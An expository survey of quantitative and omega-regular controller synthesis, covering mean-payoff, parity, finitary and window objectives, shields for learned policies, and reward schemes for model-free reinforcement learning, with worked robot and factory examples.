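For a single reward on a finite graph, the controller can guarantee the same value whether the designer defines the long-run average with liminf or limsup. In *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games*, Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues (2012) used a two-state graph to show that with two rewards, what the controller can guarantee can depend on this choice. The states can be pictured as two modes of a factory machine. Each step in mode a makes 2 units of one product, each step in mode b makes 2 units of another, and switching steps make nothing.

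Under liminf, the controller can reach an average of 1 for each product. It spends n steps in each mode, then increases n and repeats, so the share of time spent switching tends to 0. Under limsup, it can reach 2 for each product. On its nth visit to a mode, it stays until that product's running average exceeds 2 − 1/n. Since the two running averages never add up to more than 2, one is close to 0 whenever the other is close to 2. Liminf therefore suits an owner who needs a steady supply of both products.

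A controller with finite memory cannot reach exactly 1 and 1 or 2 and 2, because it eventually repeats a fixed cycle that includes some switching. If it spends 99 steps in each mode between switches, it averages 0.99 of each product. Longer stays bring it as close as desired to 1 and 1, but no finite-memory controller can come close to 2 and 2.

The choice of limit also affects how hard the game is to solve. Velner and colleagues reduced the limsup version to ordinary mean-payoff games, so the algorithms of November 2026 solve it in polynomial time. The liminf version is coNP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Restricting the players to finite memory does not make it easier. If the controller must be positional, deciding whether it can win is NP-complete, even with two rewards.

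Merging the two rewards into one generally does not avoid the problem. In the robot's earlier run with blocks of doubling length, the running share of steps with reward 1 swings between 1/3 and 2/3, and so does the share with reward 0. Each share has a liminf of 1/3, so the two liminfs add up to 2/3. If the designer adds the rewards first, every step earns 1 and the average is 1. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that neither the sum nor the minimum of two limit-average scores is always a limit-average score.

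A system can violate a limit-average specification without violating it on any word that eventually repeats a cycle, so tests that use only such words will miss the violation. Chatterjee and colleagues showed this with a word like the one with doubling blocks. Suppose a word's score is twice the long-run share of its more frequent letter. The score is at least 1 on every word that eventually repeats a cycle, but only 2/3 on the word with doubling blocks, because neither letter's share has a liminf above 1/3. If a system violates a parity specification, however, it does so on some word that eventually repeats a cycle.

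### Expected average or a guaranteed threshold

In an MDP the designer must also decide how to combine the values of the possible runs. Compare a policy whose long-run average reward is always 50 with one whose average is 0 or 100, each with probability 1/2. Both have an expected average of 50. But if the requirement is an average of at least 50, the first policy meets it with probability 1 and the second with probability 1/2. If the requirement is at least 60, the first policy never meets it, while the second still does with probability 1/2.

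Under a positional policy, if there is only one region that the run can enter and never leave, the long-run average equals its expectation with probability 1. The two can differ only if chance can lead the run into separate regions of this kind.

*Compositional Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives* (Basset, Kwiatkowska and Wiltsche, 2017) develops methods for both kinds of requirement. One example limits average energy use to 100 units per hour with probability 1. Another requires an expected 100 passengers per hour while expected fuel use stays below 50 units. Expected values suit the operator of a large fleet, whose good and bad runs roughly cancel out, but the owner of a single machine has only one run and may prefer a probability-1 guarantee.

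The contrast is sharper with several rewards. The factory controller can flip a coin on the first day to choose a mode and stay in it forever. This strategy needs one bit of memory and no repeated switching, and its expected averages are 1 and 1. But on every run, the factory eventually stops making one of the products.

### Bounded delays and windows

Parity objectives do not limit delay, and Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger addressed this in 2006 with finitary parity objectives. Each odd priority counts as a request, and each higher even priority counts as its answer. The delays between requests and answers must eventually stay below some bound, which the designer does not have to specify.

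The difference appears in a small game where a request state with priority 1 leads to a waiting state with priority 0. The environment can stay there forever or move to an answer state with priority 2, which leads back to the request. The controller wins the ordinary parity game without doing anything, since the highest recurring priority is 0 if the environment eventually waits forever and 2 otherwise. The environment wins the finitary game by waiting one step longer in each round.

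Florian Horn gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finitary parity games in 2007, when none was known for ordinary parity games. *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) extended finitary objectives to games with chance, where requiring a bounded delay can be too strict. For example, the door of the robot described earlier jams with probability 1/10 on each attempt. With probability 1, streaks of jams of every length eventually occur, so no bound on the delay holds forever. The robot therefore satisfies its Büchi objective with probability 1 but the finitary version with probability 0.

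Prompt LTL, which Orna Kupferman, Nir Piterman and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2007, brings the same idea to temporal logic. It adds an operator for "eventually, within some fixed but unnamed bound". The synthesis method adds a signal that the controller must switch between red and green infinitely often, and requires each promised event to happen before the colour has changed twice. A controller with finite memory must change the colour within a bounded number of steps, because otherwise the environment could force a cycle with no change. Synthesis remains doubly exponential, as for ordinary LTL. But the bound can be about twice the number of memory states in the controller, which may be far too long to be useful.

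Mean payoff also fails to limit how long the robot can go without reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step except during idle periods, when it earns nothing, and the kth idle period starts at step k³ and lasts k steps. Its mean payoff is 1, although the idle periods grow without bound. *Mean-payoff Games* (Raskin, 2013) presented window objectives as a variation on mean payoff. In the basic version, a window opens at every step, and the average reward since it opened must reach the threshold within ℓ steps. The prefix-independent version requires this only from some step on. The robot fails both versions for every ℓ and every positive threshold, because every idle period from the ℓth on lasts at least ℓ steps, and a window that opens at the start of one has an average reward of 0 for ℓ steps.

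Window games with one reward can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the graph and the window length ℓ. With several rewards, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. Designers must also choose a time scale when they set ℓ, which mean payoff does not require.

### Safety and liveness for scores

Henzinger and colleagues extended safety and liveness from yes-or-no properties to scores. Their monitor tests hypotheses of the form "the score of this run is at least v". A score is safe if the monitor can reject every wrong hypothesis of this form after finitely many steps, and co-safe if the same holds for "at most v". *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) calls a score live if there is a wrong "at least v" hypothesis that the monitor can never reject.

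The shortest response time in a run, for example, is safe, because observing one response disproves any claim that the minimum is higher than that response time. The longest is co-safe, since one response also rules out any lower maximum. The long-run average response time is both live and co-live, because any finite record is compatible with every average. The average can be infinite although the server answers every request, as when the kth response takes k steps.

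Every score is the minimum of a safe score and a live one. The safe part is the limit of the highest score still possible after each finite beginning, as the beginnings grow longer. If rewards can follow in any order, the safe part of mean payoff is always the highest reward, so it carries no information. A model of the system can add some. In the choice between Take and Wait, for example, the highest possible average falls from 2 to 1 as soon as the agent chooses Take. Discounted reward is both safe and co-safe. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first t steps adds at most γᵗ/(1 − γ), so the monitor can determine the score to any desired precision after finitely many steps.

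### Comparing several runs

Parity and mean-payoff objectives apply to one run at a time, so they cannot express requirements that compare runs. Suppose a server stores a secret bit, and its output must not depend on that bit. A server that always outputs 0 meets this requirement, as does one that always outputs 1, but a server that outputs the secret violates it. The leaking server's run with secret 0 is also a run of the server that always outputs 0, and its run with secret 1 is also a run of the server that always outputs 1. Any objective that accepts all the runs of both acceptable servers therefore accepts the leaking server too.

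Expected scores have the same limitation because they only average the scores that each run receives separately. If both of the leaking server's runs score at least θ, any average of their scores is also at least θ.

Michael Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties in 2008. HyperLTL, a logic that Clarkson, Bernd Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced in 2014, extends LTL with quantifiers over runs, so that one formula can state that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs. This added expressiveness makes synthesis undecidable in general, so no algorithm can construct a controller, or show that none exists, for every HyperLTL specification.

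## Controllers that must be both correct and efficient, 2005 to 2026

The owner of the workshop robot wants it to earn as much as possible and to keep returning to B. The robot can satisfy a Büchi objective by alternating between A and B forever, even though it earns nothing that way. If only mean payoff counts, the robot does better by never leaving A.

*Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Svozil, 2017) mentions a software example of the same problem, a synchroniser that controls when a program's threads may use shared data. Running one thread at a time keeps the program correct but makes it slow, and letting every thread run freely speeds it up but may corrupt the data.

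To get efficient behaviour, a designer can keep the specification short and add a separate measure of performance. The alternative is to write the efficient behaviour into the specification, for example by listing what the system should do in each situation. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that this is tedious and error-prone for all but small systems, and that someone who has to describe the exact behaviour might as well program it directly.

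### Mean-payoff parity games

Chatterjee and colleagues introduced mean-payoff parity games in 2005. Each state has both a priority and a reward, and the controller's payoff for a play ρ is

MP(ρ) if ρ satisfies the parity objective, and −∞ otherwise.

The −∞ means that no amount of reward can make up for violating the parity objective.

Suppose the robot stays in A for m steps before each trip to B. A round takes m + 2 steps and earns m, so the average is m/(m + 2). This is 0 for m = 0, about 0.83 for m = 10 and 0.98 for m = 98. It approaches 1 as m grows but never reaches it.

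No other finite-memory strategy reaches an average of 1 either. A robot with k memory states and no randomness eventually repeats a cycle, and each round of the cycle contains at most k steps in A, one for each memory state. At least one of those steps moves the robot to B and earns nothing, and the visit to B takes another step. The robot therefore earns at most k − 1 in k + 1 steps. An average of 0.99 requires at least 199 memory states.

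With infinite memory the robot can earn exactly 1. It stays in A for 1 step before the first trip, 2 steps before the second, 3 before the third and so on. After n rounds it has earned n(n + 1)/2 in n(n + 1)/2 + 2n steps, so its average is

(n + 1)/(n + 5),

which tends to 1. Within a round the average rises during the stay and falls during the trip, so its low points also tend to 1, and the liminf is 1. The robot still visits B infinitely often.

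Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the controller has an optimal strategy in every mean-payoff parity game it can win, and that the environment needs at most finite memory. The controller's strategy resembles the robot's. If the dominant priority is even, the controller alternates between playing for reward and forcing a visit to that priority, and it plays for reward longer each time. Sometimes the environment can keep the token in a region where the controller cannot force such a visit. While the token is there, the controller follows an optimal strategy for the smaller game on that region, which also satisfies the parity objective if the token never leaves.

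### Inspections that become ever rarer

An owner would probably not want the optimal robot, because its advantage over a fixed schedule is small and takes a long time to appear. A fixed-schedule robot with m = 198 averages 0.99 at the end of every round. The optimal robot, whose stays keep growing, needs 395 rounds, or 79,000 steps, to catch up. From then on it gains at most one percentage point, while the time between inspections grows without limit.

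The objective also doesn't limit how quickly the stays grow. A robot that doubles its stay each time, from 1 step to 2, 4, then 8, has a mean payoff of 1 too. If a step takes one second, its fortieth inspection comes after about 35,000 years.

Paying the robot for inspections does not solve this. If each visit to B earns c, a robot that stays m steps per trip averages

(m + c)/(m + 2) = 1 + (c − 2)/(m + 2).

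If c is above 2, the best choice is m = 0, and the robot only inspects. If c is below 2, a larger m is always better, and never inspecting is best. At c = 2, all schedules are equally good. So no value of c makes inspecting every hundred steps the unique best choice.

With a deadline, the robot can achieve the best average using finite memory. If the specification automaton rejects any run with more than 98 rewarded steps between visits to B, that average is 98/100. But the designer then has to decide how often the robot should inspect, which the original objective left open. Mean-payoff parity suits cases where the event has to recur but how often it does so has no practical importance, and those may be uncommon.

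### Thresholds, randomness and batteries

Many owners would accept an average above some level. If the robot must average strictly more than 0.9, m = 19 is enough, since 19/21 is about 0.905. A strict threshold leaves some slack, which the robot can use for regular inspections. If the average must be at least 1, there is no slack and the robot needs infinite memory.

A robot that randomises can meet both requirements without a counter or any other memory. Suppose it leaves A with probability 1/20 at each step. It then stays 19 steps per trip on average, and with probability 1 its long-run average is 0.905 and it visits B infinitely often. Randomising saves more memory when trips carry a larger penalty. If staying earns 1, a trip loses a million and the average must be positive, a deterministic robot has to count past a million, while a randomising one only needs a small enough probability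 of leaving.

In *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, Dantam and Mayr (2026) proved that every finite MDP has an optimal memoryless randomised strategy when the objective is parity together with a mean payoff above 0. Deterministic strategies can need exponentially many memory states.

They then considered games with both chance and an opponent. Hugo Gimbert and Edon Kelmendi had earlier given a general way to extend strategies from MDPs to such games. It applies to prefix-independent objectives for which interleaving two successful runs always gives another successful run. The controller remembers the environment's latest choice at each state the environment controls, and plays as if the environment will keep making those choices. With 20 such states and two choices at each, the controller must distinguish 2²⁰ combinations, about a million.

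Dantam and Mayr showed that this exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. They built games with several simultaneous mean-payoff requirements in which the controller needs exponentially many memory states, even if it may randomise. In MDPs with such requirements, it needs no memory. For mean-payoff parity games, by contrast, a controller that may randomise needs at most as many memory states as there are even priorities, and some games require that many.

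Energy parity games use a battery's charge in place of the average payoff. Each move charges or drains the battery, and the controller must satisfy the parity objective without letting the charge fall below zero. Suppose each step in A adds 1 unit and a trip to B uses 10. A robot that starts with an empty battery can charge for ten steps, make the trip and repeat. This strategy needs only finite memory.

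A long-run average of zero does not guarantee that a battery will last. Suppose staying in A neither charges nor drains the battery, and each trip uses 1 unit. If the robot makes trips around steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, its average consumption tends to 0, but it will eventually empty any battery. Dantam and Mayr use the same pattern of losses to explain why the threshold "at least 0" can require infinite memory.

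Krishnendu Chatterjee and Laurent Doyen showed in 2010 how to convert mean-payoff parity games into energy parity games. In a game with n states and whole-number rewards, they add 1/(n + 1) to every reward. A cycle without repeated states that loses energy loses an average of at least 1/n per step, so it still loses energy after the change. A cycle that broke even now gains a little energy, which the controller can save for the occasional trips that the parity objective requires. The controller wins the new game exactly when it can satisfy the parity objective with a mean payoff of at least 0 in the old one. This conversion placed mean-payoff parity games in NP and co-NP, and solvers still use it.

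### Ranking correct systems

*Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) applied the combination of parity and mean-payoff objectives to the design of reactive systems. Its example is the specification that every request gets a response. Among the systems that satisfy it, a designer may prefer one that responds quickly and sends no unnecessary responses.

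These are two measures of performance, and Bloem and colleagues compare systems lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words: the second measure matters only if the first is tied. Consider three servers that all meet the specification:

| Server | Worst average number of requests left waiting per step | Worst average number of unnecessary responses per step |
|---|---|---|
| Responds at every step | 0 | 1 |
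| Responds only to requests, at once | 0 | 0 |
| Responds only to requests, one step late | 1 | 0 |

The server that responds immediately, and only to requests, is best whichever measure is ranked first. The order of the measures decides whether the wasteful server or the slow one comes second. For requirements that a single step can violate, synthesis amounts to solving a game with a lexicographic mean payoff. Recurring requirements add a parity objective. The designer only has to rank the measures, without deciding how many unnecessary responses are worth one step of delay.

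These scores come from the worst environment for each server. The slow server scores 1 because a client might send a request at every step, even if real clients rarely do. A designer who knows roughly how clients behave may care more about the average case.

### Surely and almost surely

An objective holds surely if every possible run satisfies it, and almost surely if the runs that satisfy it have probability 1. The robot with the jamming door visits B infinitely often almost surely, but not surely, because the door could jam every time. One checks whether a strategy wins surely by letting an adversary choose the random outcomes.

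A run of probability zero can still matter, because the probabilities come from a model that may be wrong. If the model treats each jam as independent, endless jamming has probability zero, but it could happen if the hinge can rust solid. A sure guarantee holds even when the probabilities are wrong, as long as the model includes every possible move.

Almagor, Kupferman and Velner (2016), in *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis*, studied controllers that must satisfy a parity objective surely and, subject to that, minimise their expected average cost. One of their examples shows how much a sure guarantee can cost. The controller starts in a state that costs 1 per step, where staying forever would violate the parity objective. It has two ways to avoid this:

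- It can gamble. With probability 1/2 it reaches a state with priority 2, at a cost of 10, and it can then go back to the cheap state. Otherwise the gamble fails and it can try again.
- It can leave for good to a state that satisfies the parity objective but costs 10 at every step.

If the parity objective only has to hold almost surely, the controller never needs to leave. It waits in the low-cost state, tries the action with a random outcome until it succeeds, and then waits again. By waiting longer, it can bring the average cost as close to 1 as desired using finite memory.

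If the objective must hold surely, the controller has to leave after some number of consecutive failures, because staying through endless failures would violate the objective. A controller with finite memory can stay through only a bounded number of consecutive failures. With probability 1, a streak of that length eventually occurs, so the controller leaves and its average cost is 10.

With infinite memory, the controller can bring its expected average cost back down to almost 1. In round i, it waits for a long time and then gambles up to i + 10 times, leaving only if every attempt fails. The probability that it ever leaves is at most 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻¹² + 2⁻¹³ + … = 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the waits grow fast enough, the expected average cost is at most 1 + 9/1024, or about 1.01. More attempts per round bring the cost closer to 1, but no strategy achieves exactly 1, because a sure guarantee always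 leaves some chance of incurring the cost of 10.

Almagor and colleagues gave algorithms for finding the best cost with finite and with infinite memory. Both run in polynomial time, apart from solving parity games. They applied the method to two extensions of ordinary synthesis. In one, the designer describes undesirable patterns with small automata and assigns a penalty to each. One such pattern is a signal flipping between 0 and 1, because these flips are the main source of power consumption in chips. In the other, the controller should read as few input signals as possible. It needs to read a signal in a given state only if the signal's value can affect the next state, and the cost is the expected number of signals read per step.

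The parity objective makes this harder than combining two mean-payoff requirements. A controller that has fallen below a required average can switch to a safer strategy until it recovers, as often as necessary. But if it keeps violating a parity objective in the same way, nothing it does in between can make up for the violations.

Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017), in *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, considered two parity objectives, where one must hold surely and the other with at least a given probability. For example, a drone might have to return to a charger infinitely often on every run, and photograph a target infinitely often with probability 1. In their own example, the controller again plays in rounds. In round i, it repeats a risky action until it reaches a desired state or has tried often enough that the chance of every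 attempt failing is below 2⁻ⁱ. If every attempt fails, it makes one detour that protects the sure objective before starting the next round. These failure probabilities add up to at most 1, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many detours occur with probability 1. The sure objective therefore holds on every run, and the other objective holds with probability 1.

The controller in that example needs infinite memory. But finite memory is always enough if the second requirement is only to reach a target once with a given probability, because the controller can then ignore the target and follow a strategy for the sure objective.

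### A surveillance robot

Robots that monitor an environment or collect data have to return to certain places repeatedly. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, model such a robot as an MDP whose actions have costs. The specification is an LTL formula in which one proposition, such as "the robot is uploading data", marks the end of a cycle. The method looks for a policy with the lowest expected cost per cycle among those with the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

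Cost per cycle treats delay differently from cost per step. Suppose a robot can return to its upload station by a direct route with 3 steps and a total cost of 3, or by a slow one with 8 steps and a total cost of 4. The slow route is cheaper per step, at 0.5 instead of 1, but the direct route is cheaper per upload. If every step costs something, making cycles longer and longer drives the cost per cycle to infinity, so this measure avoids the problem of inspections that become ever rarer. (Free steps would still allow the robot to loiter.)

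The earlier conference paper, *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2011), connected this problem to the usual average cost per step. The connection amounts to a small change in Howard's bias equation. Let λ be the average cost per cycle and c(s, a) the cost of action a in state s, and let v(s′) be 1 if arriving in s′ completes a cycle and 0 otherwise. For a policy whose runs all have the same long-run behaviour,

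h(s) = c(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) [ h(s′) − λ v(s′) ].

Howard's equation subtracts the average at every step, and this one subtracts λ only when a cycle ends. Take the robot with the door that jams one time in ten, let every step cost 1, and let each arrival at B complete a cycle. If the robot always heads for B, the equations are

h(A) = 1 + 0.1 h(A) + 0.9 (h(B) − λ)

h(B) = 1 + h(A).

Setting h(B) to 0 gives h(A) = −1 and λ = 1.9/0.9, or about 2.11. This agrees with a direct count, since the robot needs 10/9 attempts on average to reach B and one step to return.

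Suppose each ordinary cycle costs 2, but the LTL formula also requires the robot to visit a remote sensor infinitely often, and a cycle that includes the sensor costs 10. With k ordinary cycles for each visit to the sensor, the average cost per cycle is (2k + 10)/(k + 1). This is 2.08 for k = 99 and approaches 2 as k grows, without reaching it. The lowest possible cost again requires ever rarer visits, this time to the sensor, because only uploads count as cycles.

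Ding and colleagues derived a sufficient condition for a policy to be optimal for the formulas in the 2011 paper. Svoreňová, Černá and Belta (2013), in *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints*, called the existing solutions suboptimal and gave an optimal one for specifications that include a surveillance task.

### A robot that communicates as little as possible

Pruekprasert, Eberhart and Dubut (2021), in *Fast Synthesis for Symbolic Self-triggered Control under Right-recursive LTL Specifications*, used a mean-payoff parity game to reduce communication. In self-triggered control, the controller sends the robot a steering signal and its duration, then sends nothing more until the signal ends. Longer signals require fewer messages, but the controller cannot correct the robot's course while a signal lasts.

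The robot moves in a plane, and its speed can differ from nominal by up to 3%. Its position and heading vary continuously, so Pruekprasert and colleagues divided them into cells to get a finite game. The controller chooses a signal that lasts 1 or 2 time units and receives a reward equal to that duration. The environment then chooses the next cell from those the robot might reach. The controller must satisfy an LTL formula and keep the mean payoff at 1.5 or above, so in the long run at least half of its signals must last 2 time units.

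The controller observes the robot only when a signal ends, but the formula applies to the whole path. The game therefore counts a region as visited only if every path between the two cells passes through it, and treats the robot as staying in a region only if no such path leaves it. Any controller the method finds is correct for the real robot, but if it finds none, a finer division into cells might still yield one.

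The games are large, and Pruekprasert and colleagues reduced them in two ways. They removed all states that the robot cannot reach from its starting point, and they pruned signals that looked unpromising when the program looked up to ten signals ahead. They tested four specifications with a time limit of five hours:

| Specification | Full game | Reachable states only | Reachable states after pruning |
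|---|---|---|---|
| Keep returning to one region | 202 s (82,272 states) | 36 s (12,866) | 33 s (4,920) |
| Keep moving between two regions | 16,131 s (658,176) | 853 s (33,780) | 157 s (4,497) |
| Stay on the left until settling in the upper part, and keep visiting the right | over 5 hours (709,506) | 2,351 s (35,107) | 211 s, no controller found (12,853) |
| A similar task in a larger area | over 5 hours (1,181,964) | over 5 hours (69,744) | 964 s (39,339) |

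For the second specification, the two reductions cut the time from about four and a half hours to under three minutes. For the third, pruning removed every winning strategy, which made the task wrongly appear impossible. That search took only 211 seconds, so an engineer could try pruning first and, if it finds no strategy, repeat the search without it. These results are for one robot with three coordinates on a coarse grid, and even so the largest game had more than a million states.

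### Shields around learned policies

The methods so far build the controller from scratch, but engineers often already have a policy that earns a high reward, for example from reinforcement learning, and want to add a guarantee without retraining it. A shield is a program that monitors such a policy as it runs and changes its actions when necessary.

To build a safety shield, an algorithm first finds all the states from which the controller can stay safe forever. The shield then blocks every action that could lead out of this set and leaves the policy free to choose among the rest. This blocks no more than necessary, because every strategy that keeps the system safe avoids these actions.

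Blocking actions this way does not ensure that events recur. If the robot stays in A for one more step, it can still visit B infinitely often afterwards, so no single step in A violates the objective. A shield that intervenes only when failure would otherwise be certain would never intervene, and the robot could stay in A forever. If the shield always blocked staying, the robot would alternate between A and B and earn nothing. A useful shield must take into account how long the robot has already stayed in A.

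Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, developed a suitable description of what the controller may do. A strategy template places three kinds of condition on the controller's moves:

- The controller must never use an unsafe edge.
- It may use a co-live edge only finitely often.
- A live group is a set of edges. If the play visits the starting states of these edges infinitely often, the controller must use at least one edge of the group infinitely often.

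For the robot, the template is a live group containing only the edge from A to B. It allows every schedule with infinitely many inspections, including all the strategies with fixed m and the one with growing stays. Co-live edges are used for objectives such as "eventually stop visiting B", which allow a move for a while but forbid it in the long run.

The algorithm for parity games collects these conditions while following Zielonka's recursion and has the same worst-case running time. Every strategy that follows the resulting template wins, but some winning strategies do not follow it. For example, suppose the controller must keep visiting d. From a it can move directly to d, or to b, where the environment chooses between a and d. A controller could try b first and move to d itself only if the environment returns it to a. If the environment always chooses d, this controller wins without ever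 using the edge from a to d, although the template requires it to.

Templates are easy to combine when a designer adds requirements later. The algorithm computes a template for the new parity objective and merges it with the old one. If the merged conditions conflict, for example because every edge from some state is unsafe or co-live, the algorithm recomputes the templates so that the play eventually avoids that state. This method can miss solutions. In one small example, the controller can win from every state, but the algorithm finds no winning states.

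Anand and colleagues tested the method on games adapted from a synthesis competition, including more than 1,400 with added random parity objectives. Their tool found all the winning states in every game it finished. When the added objectives arrived one at a time, it averaged 91 milliseconds, compared with 208 for a generalisation of Zielonka's algorithm that starts again for each new objective, and it was faster in 97% of cases. They also simulated broken actuators by disabling random edges in over 200 games. Even with 30% of edges missing, the missing edges did not conflict with the original template in most games, so the controller could switch to other permitted edges without solving the game again.

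Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, turned templates into shields. At each step, a learned policy typically gives a probability to each available action, and the shield adjusts these numbers with counters:

1. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to 0.
2. For a co-live action, it subtracts γ times the number of times the policy has already used it.
3. For an action in a live group, it adds γ times the number of visits to the group's starting states since the policy last used the group.
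4. It rescales the results to add up to 1, removes any action whose share is at most a small threshold θ, and rescales again.

(Here γ is the strength of enforcement and has nothing to do with discounting.) Suppose a learned policy leaves A with probability 0.01 at each step, and set γ to 0.01 and θ to 0.005. After c steps in A without a departure, the shielded probability of leaving is

(0.01 + 0.01c)/(1 + 0.01c).

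This is 0.10 after 10 steps and about 0.5 after 100. After 19,700 steps, the share for staying falls to θ and the robot has to leave, so it visits B infinitely often on every run. In practice it leaves far sooner, which cuts the average stay from 99 steps to about 12 and the average reward from 0.98 to about 0.86.

The unshielded policy in this example also visits B infinitely often with probability 1. Anand and colleagues note that this is true of any policy that gives every action positive probability, provided the robot can get from every state to every other. But on a large map, such a robot may reach the required place very rarely, and only by accident. The shield lets an operator control how often the robot goes there, by raising γ when an inspection is urgent and lowering it afterwards.

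The shielded policy loses less reward when γ is smaller. Anand and colleagues proved that, for Büchi objectives on such maps, suitable values of γ and θ bring its average reward as close as desired to that of the original policy. For general parity objectives, the map must also allow the controller to follow every odd priority with a higher even one. The shield needs the graph of possible transitions, though not the probabilities or rewards, so an agent that must learn both objectives in an unknown MDP needs other methods.

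Anand and colleagues ran their main experiment on 383 randomly generated grids, 5 to 13 cells wide, with walls between some cells. They trained a robot to maximise its average reward and then required it to keep visiting certain other cells, which were far from the rewards in 189 grids and close to them in 194. Each test ran for 100,000 steps. They compared this robot with one that simply chose random actions more often.

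At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the required cells much more often than the randomised one. The randomised robot's visit frequency stayed very low because it wandered over the whole grid. Raising γ increased visits but reduced the reward, which fell faster when the required cells were far away. Anand and colleagues could not compare their shield with the most similar earlier shields because their tools were not available.

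They also applied the shield to a simulated lunar lander, whose learned policy landed safely but not necessarily on the landing pad. A safety shield can prevent crashes, but its objective doesn't require the lander to reach the pad. They divided the lander's continuous state space into a grid and gave the new shield a Büchi objective for the pad, and the shield guided the lander there.

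## Translating automaton acceptance into reward, 2014 to 2020

A shield needs a graph of the possible transitions, and the exact algorithms for parity objectives in MDPs also need the transition probabilities. An agent in an unfamiliar environment starts with neither, so from 2014 researchers tried to translate specifications into rewards that would lead an ordinary learning algorithm to satisfy the specification by maximizing its reward.

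The usual algorithm was Q-learning. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the discounted reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes a in s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it updates

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum is over actions a′ in s′, and α determines how much one new observation counts. Q-learning is model-free, which means that it never estimates the transition probabilities. The specification automaton doesn't need them either. It reads only what the agent observes, so the agent can track the automaton's state as it goes and learn values for pairs of environment state and automaton state.

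In 2020, Hahn, Perez and colleagues set two requirements for reward schemes in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*. A scheme is faithful if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification, and effective if standard algorithms learn such a policy quickly and reliably.

### Paying for every visit

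For a Büchi objective, the simplest scheme pays 1 for each visit to an accepting state. Consider two policies that both start in an accepting state. Policy X visits an accepting state at every step, but with probability 0.01 per step it breaks down for good. Policy Y visits one every 200 steps, forever. X is certain to break down eventually, so it satisfies the objective with probability 0, while Y satisfies it with probability 1. With γ = 0.99, their expected discounted rewards are

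X: 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

Y: 1/(1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) ≈ 1.15.

An agent that maximises this reward chooses X. Y earns more only if γ¹⁹⁹ exceeds 0.99, which requires γ above about 0.99995.

Raising γ works here because X keeps running the same risk until it fails, but it does not help against a policy that takes its whole risk at the start. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a steady policy, which guarantees an accepting transition every ten steps, with a gambling policy, which has a 1/2 probability of producing one at every step forever and otherwise never produces any. At γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 50 for the gambling policy and about 10 for the steady one. At γ = 0.9999, the figures are 5,000 and about 1,000. Their expected long-run averages are 0.5 and 0.1, so switching to average reward does not correct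 the ranking. Rewarding each accepting transition makes the total depend on how frequent those transitions are, which is irrelevant to a Büchi objective.

### Rewards from Rabin pairs

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, proposed the first scheme for translating automaton acceptance into reward. They translated an LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose pairs (E, F) require the run to visit E only finitely often and F infinitely often. For each pair, they rewarded the agent in F, penalised it in E and trained a separate policy. They then checked which policies satisfied the formula.

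According to their theorem, if some policy satisfies a formula with probability 1, then training on at least one of the pairs will produce such a policy, provided γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

One test of the method used a five-by-five grid, where an agent had to keep visiting regions A and B without ever entering C. Its moves were unreliable. For example, an "upper right" action moved it right or up with probability 0.4 each and otherwise left it in place. The product had 150 states, and the agent learned a satisfying policy in 600 trials of 200 steps. A second test used a simulated traffic network with two intersections, which gave a product of 11,840 states. The specification required queues on some roads to stay within a limit from some point on, and queues on others to be short infinitely often. A controller computed from an inaccurate traffic model did not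 fully meet the specification, but it often did after further learning on the true dynamics.

In 2018, Hahn and colleagues disproved the theorem with two small examples. In one, a robot starts in a corner of a two-by-two grid. It must settle forever in one of the two neighbouring cells and never enter the diagonally opposite cell. The robot can either rest or go. Going moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column otherwise. If the robot goes once and then rests forever, it satisfies the specification with probability 1.

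The Rabin automaton has one pair for each of the two neighbouring cells. An agent trained on the first pair gains nothing by resting in the second cell, so it goes again and may land in the forbidden one. Take p = 1/2, and let x be its probability of settling in the first cell. It gets there directly half the time, and a quarter of the time it returns to the start by way of the second cell, so

x = 1/2 + x/4,

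which gives x = 2/3. The trained policy therefore fails one time in three. Training on the second pair gives the same result with the cells swapped.

The other example has a single pair with E empty, so there is no penalty to adjust. A safe action satisfies the specification with certainty, but a risky action, like the gambling policy, can lead to more frequent accepting transitions. If the risky action succeeds with probability above 1/2, it has the higher average reward.

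Both failures correspond to gaps in the 2014 proof. It assumes that a policy which succeeds with probability 1 always satisfies the same pair, but in the grid, chance decides which cell the robot reaches first. It also compares a successful policy with a failing one at a state where the failing one is stuck, and assumes the successful policy would still succeed from there, which is impossible if that state is a trap. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a 2026 thesis, still describes turning a Rabin condition into a reward as "difficult, if not impossible".

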